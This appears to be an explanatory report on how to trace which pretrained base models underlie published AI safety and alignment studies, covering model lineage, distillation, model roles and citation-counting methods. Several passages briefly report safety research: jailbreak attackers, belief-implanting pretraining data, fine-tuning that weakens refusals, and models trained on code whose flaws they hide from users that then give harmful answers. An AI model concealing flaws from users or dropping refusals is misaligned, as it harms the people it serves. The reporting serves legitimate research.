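# Measuring which base models underlie published AI safety and alignment research

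## What it means for a base model to underlie a study

AI safety is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Alignment, a large part of the field, concerns how to make systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of the experimental work in both uses large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Few research groups can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most study one that a company or institute has already trained, sometimes after modifying it. Many published results therefore depend on a smaller number of original models, and anyone who wants to know whether a finding holds for language models in general needs to know which originals were used. The model names in a paper don't reliably identify them, because a named model is often a modified copy of another model with a different name.

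### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights* (or parameters). DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion of them. The *architecture* is how the weights are arranged, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect, and two models can share an architecture without having anything else in common.

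*Pretraining* begins with random weights and adjusts them on a huge body of text until the model assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, training lowers the sum

−Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Training even a small model takes a lot of data and computation. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model at the Chinese video company Bilibili. Training it took 2.8 trillion tokens and about 28 days on 128 accelerator chips.

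A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For that reason, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) introduces two instruction-tuned versions of its model, released so that people could get a feel for it. *Post-training* turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of instructions and good answers, and goes on to reinforcement learning or a related method that rewards preferred answers. Post-training uses little data compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model that reasons at length before it answers, lists about 805,000 supervised examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or some 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained the base model.

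A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights from one moment in this process. Developers publish only a few of the checkpoints they save. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, so researchers can inspect, alter and run it on their own machines. An *API model* stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it only by sending requests. Little of such a model is public. OpenAI's documentation page for *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, lists an identifier, a default snapshot, a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, and similar service details.

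### Two senses of "base model"

Researchers use "base model" in two ways. Often they mean a model without assistant training. *Position* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in testing how such models reason, defines base models as those with only pretraining and calls any model with post-training an instruct model. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) divides the Qwen2.5 releases the same way.

Other papers use "base model" to mean the model they start from and modify, whatever training it has already had. *Absolute Zero* (2025), on reinforcement learning without human-made data, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among its "base model variants". DeepSeek's table of its smaller R1 models has a "Base Model" column that includes Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Both models had already been trained as assistants, so neither is a base model in the narrower sense of a model without assistant training.

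From here on, this report uses *base model* in a strict version of the starting-point sense, to mean the pretrained model from whose weights a studied model ultimately started. There may be several modifications between the two. The model that someone changed in the last step is the *parent model*, the result is a *derivative*, and the chain of parents back to the base model is the *lineage*. For example, if someone modifies Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that model is the parent, and the base model is the pretrained Llama from which Meta made it. A *model family*, such as Qwen or Llama, is a developer's group of related releases under one name. It usually contains several base models, since developers normally pretrain each size separately.

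### How one model comes from another

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. This gives a usable criterion for descent, which is whether the new model's training started from the old model's weights.

With ordinary *fine-tuning* it did. All the weights start at the parent's values and move, usually not far.

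An *adapter* leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers beside them. In the common low-rank form, LoRA, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), on detecting Chinese AI-written text, gives the hidden size of Qwen2.5-7B as 3,584. A square matrix of that size holds 12.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 114,688, less than 1%. Researchers often upload only the adapter. That file contains no inherited weights, but it needs the parent to run, so the combined model inherits all of the parent's weights.

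*Continued pretraining* trains a model further on the same next-token objective, often with text from one field such as code. Developers call it *midtraining* when it falls between pretraining and post-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* notes that the term lacks a standard definition. Coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Composer 2 include midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). Academic experiments can use far less. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which studies how to implant beliefs in models, trained Qwen3-14B Base on about 27 million tokens, split evenly between synthetic documents connected with animal welfare and ordinary educational web text. It then instruction-tuned the result on 200,000 examples. At either scale, the resulting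 model inherits the original model's weights, and Qwen3-14B Base remains the base model through both steps.

Midtraining makes it less clear which weights are the base model, since a developer may do it before releasing anything. In that case, the first published weights count as the base model because they are the earliest ones an outsider can name. If someone continues pretraining from a published model, the result is a derivative.

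*Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model of 7 billion parameters from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but the weights are still the parent's, apart from rounding. *Pruning* deletes the weights or whole layers that seem to matter least and keeps the rest. *Merging* combines the weights of several parent models, in the simplest case by averaging them. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of OLMo 2, whose developers repeated midtraining with the data in different random orders and averaged the results. That model has several parents but only one base model. A merge of models from different pretraining runs would have more than one base model, and a count should include each one. Such merges are harder to make because a plain average of unrelated weights usually produces nonsense.

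In *training on another model's outputs*, which people now loosely call distillation, a student model trains on answers that a teacher model generates. The student's weights come from its own starting point, not from the teacher. So one version of Lucie-7B is not a derivative of ChatGPT, even though it was trained partly on instructions that ChatGPT generated.

When a project alternates between fine-tuning and distillation, the order of events is a poor guide to lineage. DeepSeek first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a small set of worked reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning. The team sampled about 600,000 reasoning examples from the resulting checkpoint. They then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned it on those examples and about 200,000 others, and applied reinforcement learning again to get DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 therefore descends from DeepSeek-V3-Base and not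 from the intermediate checkpoint, which only supplied training data.

### Hard cases

DeepSeek also used those 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models, four from Qwen2.5 weights and two from Llama weights. One of these is named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but under the definition its base model is Llama-3.1-8B, and DeepSeek-R1 is only the teacher.

Papers that use the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models are often unclear about which model they were trained from. *Enhancing Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the 32-billion-parameter version as a distilled variant of DeepSeek-R1 "leveraging the Qwen-32B architecture". This suggests that only the architecture came from Qwen, but training also started from Qwen's weights. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* correctly treats the 7-billion-parameter version as a fine-tuned Qwen, but names Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model,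 whereas DeepSeek's table lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two accounts can still agree on the base model, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is itself a specialized variant of Qwen2.5-7B, according to *Absolute Zero*. Omitting the intermediate model doesn't change which base model is counted, but it hides a large amount of mathematical training.

If DeepSeek-R1 wrote every example from which a student model learned to reason, the teacher may explain more of the student's behavior than the base model does, at least for some questions. A careful record should therefore have a separate field for teachers. The base model should still be identified by inherited weights, because descent by data has no natural stopping point. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI models, though the company says it did not add such text on purpose. *Benchmark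 of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that nobody can rule out the same for recent Llama and Mistral base models. If ancestry included data, nearly every recent model would be related to nearly every other. Inheritance of weights is narrower, and outsiders can sometimes check it with statistical tests.

Models released with "Base" in their names may already have been trained on assistant-style data. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such data by continuing one checkpoint from late in pretraining for 50,000 steps in two branches, one with 7% instruction data and one with none. The branch with instruction data scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (51.2 against 43.8), and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems (28.9 against 12.8), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference (57.8 against 63.2). Bilibili released full models of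 both kinds and named the one with instruction data Index-1.9B-Base. Li and colleagues remark that developers rarely report publicly whether pretraining included such data.

Some developers' base models show signs of having been pretrained on questions and answers. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template and had GPT-4o-mini classify each response as an answer or a continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answer rate, which led the team to call it a nearly pure base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored better without a template, averaging 38.2 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 23.8 when it was shown four worked examples, the traditional method. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions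 joined to their answers. Alibaba reports using question-and-answer data from a chat model to pretrain the mathematical models, but the evidence for the general Qwen2.5 models is only behavioral.

Sometimes the developer's own description of a model is unclear. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, a user asked the Qwen team how Qwen3.5-9B-Base had been trained, because its page described it as "pre-trained only" but listed its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training".

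These cases make it hard to define a base model by the absence of assistant training, because the amount of such training varies and developers often do not disclose it. They do not affect a count of starting points, since Qwen2.5-7B is the base model of its derivatives whatever was in its training data. The uncertainty still matters for interpreting results, particularly from experiments meant to show how a model behaves before assistant training.

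API models are the hardest case because the definition is clear but the information needed to apply it isn't public. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 in under a year. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, the company had trained no base model from scratch between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. If that is right, the pretraining behind every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was no later than GPT-4.5's, and a study that compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 may have tested the same base model twice. However, the article gives no source for the claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) covers prices, benchmark scores and the hardware used for training, but not which pretraining run the model came from. Some outside observers suspect that GPT-5.2 already came from a new run.

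OpenAI disclosed only a little more when it launched GPT-6 Astra. It described its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That makes a new base model likely, though "training run" can also cover post-training. The base model for such models should be recorded as "undisclosed", and the count of base models given as a range. For example, based on what OpenAI has published, a paper that ran all six GPT-5 versions used between one and six base models.

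### The roles a model can play

A safety paper may use several models but make claims about only one. The *object of study* is the model whose behavior the paper is about. An *attacker* writes prompts meant to make that model break its rules.

A *grader* scores answers. GPT-4o-mini did this for Liu and colleagues, and GPT-4 Turbo did it when DeepSeek compared DeepSeek-R1 with competing models on open-ended writing. Papers and benchmarks do not always name their graders.

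A *data generator* writes the questions, conversations or training examples. It can be the same model as the object of study. When Li and colleagues trained their chat model to refuse dangerous requests, they first tried human-written refusals and found that these made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. They switched to refusals the model itself wrote when instructed to refuse.

A *safety filter* screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. DeepSeek rated the safety of DeepSeek-R1 as moderate on its own and superior with its risk control system. In the system's published review prompt, DeepSeek instructs a language model to act as a content safety manager and check each answer against a list of standards. Anyone who tests the service rather than the bare weights is therefore testing the risk control system as well as DeepSeek-R1.

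The list is not closed. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a customer-service benchmark in which GPT-4.1 played the customer.

A base model *underlies* a study if any model that ran in one of these roles descends from it. The role is also worth recording, because misidentifying the model being studied changes what the finding is about, while an unrecorded grader may bias every score in the paper.

### One paper, three counts

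Suppose a paper reports how well three models refuse harmful requests. The introduction discusses GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which the authors never run. The methods section lists the three models tested: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also states that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the harmful requests, and that "an automated pipeline" filtered them, rewrote them as attacks and scored the answers. Only the code shows which models the pipeline used.

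| Model | Named in the text | Run | Role | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | no | none | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | no | none | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | yes | object of study | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | yes | object of study | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | yes | object of study, data generator | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | yes | attacker | Llama-3.1-8B |
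| A filter fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | yes | safety filter | Llama-3.1-8B |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | yes | grader | undisclosed (OpenAI) |

The paper names five models but uses six, which derive from three base models, one of them undisclosed. Three of the six started from Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama appears only once in the text, in the name of a DeepSeek release. Counting by name would attribute three of the five named models to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek pretrained none of the weights used in the experiment.

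## What the text of papers shows: mention, citation and use

The text of papers is the easiest record to search for model names. A paper *mentions* a model when the text names it, *cites* a model when it includes a formal reference for it, and *uses* a model when the researchers ran or modified it to produce a result. Papers often do one of these without the others. In the example above, the paper mentions GPT-4, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, which the text doesn't name. A count of mentions or citations can therefore overestimate the use of one model and underestimate the use of another.

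Researchers have studied this problem longer in scientific software than in AI models, and their results give a first idea of how much goes unrecorded.

### Scientific software as a precedent

Howison and Bullard (2015), in *Software in the scientific literature*, took a random sample of 90 biology articles from 2000 to 2010. A third came from the ten journals with the highest impact factors, a third from the next hundred and a third from the remaining 1,345. They searched the full articles, including captions, reference lists and supplements, and found 286 mentions of software in 59 of the articles. Of these mentions, 44% had an entry in the reference list and 31% gave only the program's name. Another 19% gave the name followed by the manufacturer and its city, as papers do for laboratory instruments.

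A name is usually enough to find a program, but programs change from version to version. When Howison and Bullard pooled all the information in an article about each program, they found a version number in 28% of cases and could locate that exact version online in only 5%. Only 11% of mentions that cited a publication about the program came with a version. Similarly, a reference to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't identify the base model, because it doesn't show which size of Qwen2.5 a team ran.

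Even finding the mentions took judgment. Two coders agreed on 68% of the mentions in a first test on 12 articles, and a later test with a new coder reached 83%. The hardest problem in the first test was deciding whether a sentence referred to a program or to the abstract scientific model behind it. The word "architecture" causes a similar difficulty in AI papers.

All these figures are shares of mentions, so they leave out software that nobody mentioned. Howison and Bullard considered recording programs that authors must have used but never named, for instance when an article reports statistics but names no statistics program. They decided this would be too speculative.

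*Improving the visibility of scholarly software work*, a 2016 grant proposal by Howison, describes an earlier attempt to find software that papers used but did not mention. Howison and a colleague interviewed the researchers behind three papers about the software they had used, then interviewed that software's developers about the packages it relied on, and so on down the chain of dependencies. Very few of the packages appeared in the papers, and none of those further down the chain did. Three papers are far too few to give a rate. Still, the packages further down are the closest thing in software to a base model, since other people's products depend on them and the person writing the paper may never deal with them directly.

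*The role of software in science* (Schindler, Bensmann and colleagues, 2022) compares two later, larger collections that people labelled by hand. Softcite contains 4,093 software mentions from 4,971 articles, mostly in biomedicine and economics. SoMeSci, which Schindler's team made, contains 3,756 mentions from 1,367 articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Its annotators also recorded what each mention was for. They distinguished *usage*, where the software contributed to the article's results, from *allusion*, where the authors only named it, and had further labels for software that the authors had created or published themselves. Schindler and colleagues then trained a program on SoMeSci and used it to extract 11.8 million mentions from 3.2 million articles. Such a program makes very large samples possible, but like a human reader, it can only find software that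 the text refers to.

The most recent of these samples, in *Understanding progress in software citation* (2022), consists of 210 mentions, each from a different article in a collection of coronavirus research. All the articles date from 2016 or later. Smith, Katz and Niemeyer published the Software Citation Principles in 2016. The Principles ask authors to cite the software itself, with any paper about it as a companion reference, and to give enough detail to identify the exact item permanently. Only three of the 210 mentions cited the software itself, and none of the three included a persistent identifier.

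| Sample | Mentions | Formally cited | Version given | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howison and Bullard: biology, 2000–2010 | 286 | 44% | 28% | 31% |
| Softcite: biomedicine and economics | 4,093 | not available | 27% | not available |
| SoMeSci: PubMed Central | 3,756 | 16% | 39% | not available |
| *Understanding progress in software citation*: coronavirus research, since 2016 | 210 | 18% | 46% | 30% |

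The table's formal citation rates of 44% and 18% come from different fields and different ways of counting, so they don't show a decline. Howison and Bullard counted every mention, including more than 20 in each of two articles, whereas the coronavirus sample has one mention per article. Their 44% includes some entries that gave only a project's name or website, and their figure for versions is for programs within articles, not single mentions. In all the samples, fewer than half of the mentions had a version, and fewer than half had a formal citation where this was recorded.

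Much of this should carry over to AI models, but the percentages don't. AI researchers also refer to their tools by informal names, cite a paper in place of the tool they ran, and leave out components that work in the background.

Software is nearly always a tool in biology, but in AI safety research a model is often the object of study, and a team that writes about how Llama responds to harmful requests can hardly avoid naming it. Models used as graders, safety filters or data generators are more like a biologist's statistics package. If the software figures apply to safety papers at all, they probably apply to these supporting models.

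A paper can describe its model too vaguely for anyone to repeat the experiment and still identify the base model. For example, a paper that doesn't specify whether it used Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can still be counted, because both have the same base model. Omitting the model's size is a problem, though, because the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions are different base models.

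A model's name can be complete and correct and still suggest the wrong developer for its base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, is a Llama model from Meta that DeepSeek fine-tuned. Better citation habits would not fix this unless authors also cited the parent model.

### From citations to uses in half a million papers

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the use of AI models across all of science. Earlier estimates of the share of publications that use AI ranged from 0.75% by 2025 to 5.3% as early as 2021, partly because researchers had counted keywords or citations. The paper counts *foundation models*, meaning pretrained models that are expensive to build and that others can adapt to many tasks. These include image and protein models as well as language models.

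The researchers began with a list of 2,100 AI systems from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models. They removed entries that nobody could reuse as a pretrained model, such as the original Transformer, which was only an architecture, and kept 1,629 models released by 2024. Most entries in the database qualified by meeting some test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Few of the fine-tuned copies that individuals upload online would pass such a test.

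For each model with its own paper, the team then looked up that paper in Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million publications, and retrieved everything that cited it. This gave 522,248 papers. A model announced only in a blog post has no paper to look up, so this method can't find its users.

A fault in Semantic Scholar's interface initially made 62% of the open-access papers appear to have no reference data. The interface sometimes dropped results when the team requested 200 or more papers at once.

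From the citing papers the team extracted 1,432,152 places where the authors cited a model, each with three sentences of context. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted these into three classes:

- *background*, where the authors refer to the model but don't run it;
- *usage*, where they run it without changing its weights;
- *customization*, where they train it further, for example by fine-tuning.

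The team asked GPT-4.1-mini to answer as if it had written the sentences, and to pick the option that described what it had done with the model. They also tried giving a language model the whole paper, relying on the section where the citation appeared, and using older citation classifiers, but three sentences and a direct question worked best. To measure the errors, they labelled 100 randomly chosen sentences for each class by hand.

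Many papers introduce several models at once. The first Llama paper, for instance, covers versions from 7 billion parameters upward. The team therefore gave a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, each ambiguous citation with a list of the possible versions, and it chose one or answered "UNCLEAR". The team divided the unclear citations among the versions in proportion to the clear ones. If 80 clear citations point to a 7-billion-parameter version and 20 to a 70-billion-parameter version, each unclear citation adds 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. This is reasonable for totals, but it assumes that authors who cite vaguely use the same mix of models as those who cite precisely. The method also identifies only the named version and does not trace a derivative back to its base model.

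Trišović and colleagues count a paper as a customizer if any of its sentences has the customization label, and otherwise as a user if any sentence has the usage label. They group users and customizers together as *adopters*. A single mislabelled sentence can therefore make a paper a false adopter, and the risk grows with the number of background citations, so it is highest for long literature reviews. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly labelled 2.8% of background sentences as usage and 1.8% as customization, or 4.6% in total. If the errors are independent, a paper that cites a model five times purely as background has a 21% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, and a paper that does so ten times has a 38% chance.

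To estimate the number of false adopters, the team focused on papers with exactly one sentence labelled as adoption, because a person can settle such a case by checking that sentence. They checked samples from papers with 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13 citing sentences to find what share of the one-sentence adopters were false. They then used the classifier's error rate to work out what fraction of all false adopters would have exactly one such sentence, scaled up accordingly, and subtracted the result. Where they had to choose a value, they erred towards removing too many papers.

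They made no such correction for adopting papers that the classifier missed, for two reasons. Adopting papers contain ten citing sentences on average, of which 2.9 describe adoption, and the classifier would have to miss all of those 2.9 to miss the paper. Adopters are also rare. By their calculation, a false-negative rate of 5% would mean that the true share of publications that customize a model is about 0.32% rather than 0.3%, whereas a false-positive rate of 5% would raise the apparent share to about 0.48%, because far more papers could be mislabelled.

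The team could read only open-access papers, so they weighted these to account for the rest. If 300 papers cited a model in some year and the team could read 100, each of the 100 counts as three. This works if paywalled papers use models in the same way as free ones. In eleven fields, including law, philosophy and political science, each readable paper from 2024 would have had to count as 15 or more, so the team left these fields out of most of their results. Part of the literature on AI governance and ethics presumably falls in those fields.

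### Why citations overcount and undercount at once

Trišović and colleagues found that raw citations had overstated adoption by 160% over the preceding five years. For every 100 papers that adopted a foundation model, there were 260 that cited one. Most authors who cite a model are only discussing it. Without the correction for false positives, the classifier's labels would have overstated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%.

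This is good evidence against treating citations as uses, and against assuming that incomplete citation always makes counts too low. However, the 160% compares citing papers only with the adopters that this method can detect. Trišović and colleagues point out that the method misses authors who use a model and never cite it. It also misses those who cite a model once in the introduction, as background, and later run it without citing it again, because the three sentences around the citation give no sign of the use. If there were 60 undetected adopters for every 100 detected ones, citations would overstate adoption by about 63%. Nobody has measured the real number, so the 160% is better read as the size of one error than as the net error.

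The two errors also affect different models. If the model list covered every model in the invented safety paper from the previous section, and the paper cited each model it named, a careful pipeline would class the citations of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 in the introduction as background. From the methods section, it would count both distilled models toward DeepSeek, which introduced them in the DeepSeek-R1 paper, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward Qwen. It would not record the Llama attacker, the Llama-based filter or GPT-4o-mini. The pipeline would therefore correctly discard GPT-4, which a raw citation count would have included, but it would still count no models toward Llama, although half of the models in the experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B.

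For this reason, the total can be correct while the models' shares of it are wrong. Citation counts overstate the use of widely discussed models and understate the use of models that run inside other people's pipelines with little discussion. Multiplying all the counts by one correction factor would not correct the ranking of base models.

Since 2019, 78% of the adopted models had open weights. Adoptions of open-weight models involved customization in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models. Customization creates derivatives, so much of the scientific use of open-weight models produces new models with their own names, which later papers may cite instead of the original.

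But vision models accounted for 62% of all usage in this research. In computer science, the most common models from 2019 to 2024 were ResNet-152, an image-recognition network (12% of adoptions), and BERT-Large, a text model from 2018 (8%). Safety research on chatbots uses quite different models, so the 160% figure may not hold there.

### Sixty-two language models

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, applied nearly the same method to language models alone. For 62 models from 54 papers, Trišović retrieved 108,514 citing papers from a February 2026 Semantic Scholar snapshot. The classifier marked 22,504 of these, about one in five, as adopters. Citations appear to overstate the use of language models even more than the use of foundation models in general.

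Some of that gap comes from the classifier, though. Trišović reports its error rates for single sentences. It labels 6.0% of background sentences as adoption (the false-positive rate). It recognizes only 57.6% of the sentences that describe adopting a model (the recall) and treats the rest as background.

The classifier's low recall does little harm for Trišović's purpose, which is to track how the use of each model rises and falls over time. She measures each model against its own peak, so if the classifier misses the same fraction of uses every year, the curve keeps its shape. She is right to worry more about false positives.

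Counting base models requires identifying use, where misses matter more. Trišović calls false negatives negligible because one correctly labelled sentence is enough to count a paper as an adopter. If errors are independent, the chance of missing every adoption sentence is about 8% for a paper with three and 42% for a paper with only one. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an author who describes a model's role unclearly once will often do so again. A model under study tends to appear in many sentences of a methods section, while a grader may get one line, so the classifier probably misses supporting models much more often than models under study. Supporting models are also the ones authors are most likely not to mention at all.

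A smaller problem in the other direction is that the correction for false adopters still uses the 2025 error rates, which total 4.6%, instead of the newer 6.0%. If the higher figure is right, the correction removes slightly too few papers. Standard formulas can adjust a count for both kinds of error, but someone would first have to measure the error rates on safety papers.

The study included only models with at least three years of observed adoption, which ruled out any released after 2023. Its sample includes GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Pythia but no Qwen, DeepSeek or Llama 3 models, which limits what the study can show about current research.

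Trišović also treats each released model as a separate unit, because scientists choose particular releases. T5 and FLAN-T5 have separate entries, although FLAN-T5 is a fine-tuned T5 with the same base model. As a check, she merges models into what she calls lineages, which are successive generations such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI pretrained those separately, so using lineages to count base models would combine some that are different.

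The main finding is that models now go out of use faster. Adoption peaked about 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 2.0 years after release for models from 2022. The estimate for 2023 is 1.5 years, but it rests on only three annual data points. Across the sample, with each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter and the period above half the peak was 23% shorter. The pattern held when Trišović controlled for model size and when she varied the minimum age for inclusion.

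A list of models to search for goes out of date quickly. Requiring three years of data before listing a model now excludes many models until after their peak. A study of base models in current safety papers would have to build its list from the papers, by collecting every name that looks like a model's and identifying it afterward.

Uncited use could explain part of the decline in citations. Trišović notes that once a model becomes part of standard pipelines, people may keep using it without citing it. She argues that this mostly affects older, established models, so lifespans have, if anything, shortened more than she estimates. A citation-based count of base models also misses this uncited use, and it most undercounts the models that researchers take for granted.

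### Reading the papers by hand

People can read the papers instead of using a classifier. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) did this in *The Use of Open Models in Research* at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. They wanted to know what researchers do with open-weight models that they could not do with closed ones.

They chose eight model families, mainly by downloads and benchmark rankings on Hugging Face, and searched a collection of more than 260 million articles for papers with a family's name in the title or abstract. They kept papers with at least two citations and reviewed up to 100 per family, starting with the most cited. After reading the abstracts, they discarded papers that clearly didn't need a model's weights. They then searched the full text of the rest and copied a passage showing each use. A second or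 third reader reviewed difficult papers.

| Model family | Papers found with 2+ citations | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,163 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama-2 | 522 | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon | 229 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama-3 | 226 | 100 | 50 |
| Mistral | 197 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen | 35 | 35 | 11 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Phi-3 | 11 | 11 | 6 |

Some papers appear under more than one family. Miller and colleagues reviewed 516 distinct papers, and 242 of them needed access to model weights. About two-thirds of those 242 involved fine-tuning. The next most common uses were examining a model's internals and compressing a model, at 27% each.

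The last column, where Mistral is first, is not a ranking because of the limit of 100 papers per family. If the same proportions held for all the papers in the first column, about 570 GPT-2 papers and 130 Mistral papers would have needed the weights. Even that comparison is uncertain, since highly cited papers may not be typical and GPT-2 had several more years to accumulate them. Miller and colleagues say they wanted to find the variety of uses, not to capture all research with these models.

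Their review does confirm, without any AI classifier, that counting the papers that name a model overstates how many use it. For comparison, they checked papers that name a closed model in the title or abstract. Of 100 such papers for GPT-4, 64 used a GPT-4 model, and of 95 for Claude 3, 65 used a Claude 3 model. So about a third of these papers did not use the model they named. Keyword searches also returned papers unrelated to the models, often for Qwen and Phi-3.

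Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, since researchers can do the same with a closed one, so their count of 242 leaves out some papers that used the eight families. The exclusion makes sense for their question, but it removes a lot of safety research. They list jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules), inducing false statements, and testing for bias among the things researchers do by prompting closed models. A safety paper that tested Llama-3 only in these ways would not be among the 242.

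The review also excluded derivatives, searching only for models that the original developers released. A study of a fine-tuned Llama model with a new name would enter the sample only if its title or abstract also contained the word "Llama". The review therefore can't show how much a base model is used through its derivatives, which may account for most of the use of some model families.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that selecting papers by title and abstract misses those that use a model without naming it there, but they see no reason to think that those papers use open models in systematically different ways. This may be true for a catalog of techniques, but it is much less plausible for the roles that models play in an experiment. Authors name a model in the abstract when the paper is about that model or when its performance is a selling point. They seldom mention there which model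 scored the answers or wrote the test questions. A sample chosen by abstract will therefore include many models that were studied and few that were used as graders, however carefully people read the papers afterward.

### What this means for safety papers

None of these three studies gives a separate figure for safety or alignment papers. Trišović and colleagues divide science into 23 broad fields, so safety papers are counted with the rest of computer science and linguistics. Trišović's later paper counts models across all fields together, and Miller and colleagues did not select by field. The CSET review includes individual safety studies, but these few examples are not enough to calculate a rate. In one, researchers in Singapore edited particular layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models to make them resist jailbreaks. In another, a team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on a handful of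 harmful examples and found that the models then refused fewer harmful requests.

Readers could count the models used in safety research from a sample of a few hundred papers. They would have to search the full text and the appendices, since graders and prompts often appear only in the appendices. They would need to record each model's role as well as its name, and distinguish papers that used a grader without naming it from papers that used no grader. An unnamed grader is a missing value, and recording it as zero would produce an undercount. Having two people read a share of the papers would show how often they disagree, which in Howison and Bullard's first test was about a third of the time.

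Such a study would probably find that authors nearly always name the model they are studying but are less consistent about naming the other models they use. This is a guess based on how people write about software. From the text alone, even a careful reader can't identify a model that the authors never mention, or a derivative's parent when only the derivative is named, which is often the case. In both cases, the code and model files are better evidence than the paper.

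## What code and model repositories show

Many research teams publish the code for their experiments on GitHub and link to it from the paper. Code has to specify a model to load it, so it often identifies models that aren't named in the paper. For an open-weight model, the identifier usually leads to a Hugging Face page, where the uploader may have recorded which model it was derived from. If none of these links is missing, anyone can trace a paper to its base models.

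### Tracing one safety paper

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a good paper to trace because the team released both code and models. They fine-tuned several assistant models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. Some of the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was the open-weight model that behaved most like it.

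The paper links to a GitHub repository with a folder for the open-weight experiments. A settings file in that folder lists the model to train as "unsloth/Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct". The part before the slash is the Hugging Face account that uploaded the model, which belongs to Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software and re-uploads popular models. Starting with Unsloth's upload, each model's page lists the model it was derived from.

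| Where to look | Model named there | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | the model as the authors describe it |
| Settings file on GitHub | unsloth/Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Unsloth's copy |
| Page of Unsloth's copy | Qwen/Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's original |
| Page of Alibaba's original | Qwen/Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | the coding model before assistant training |
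| Page of that coding model | Qwen/Qwen2.5-32B | the base model |

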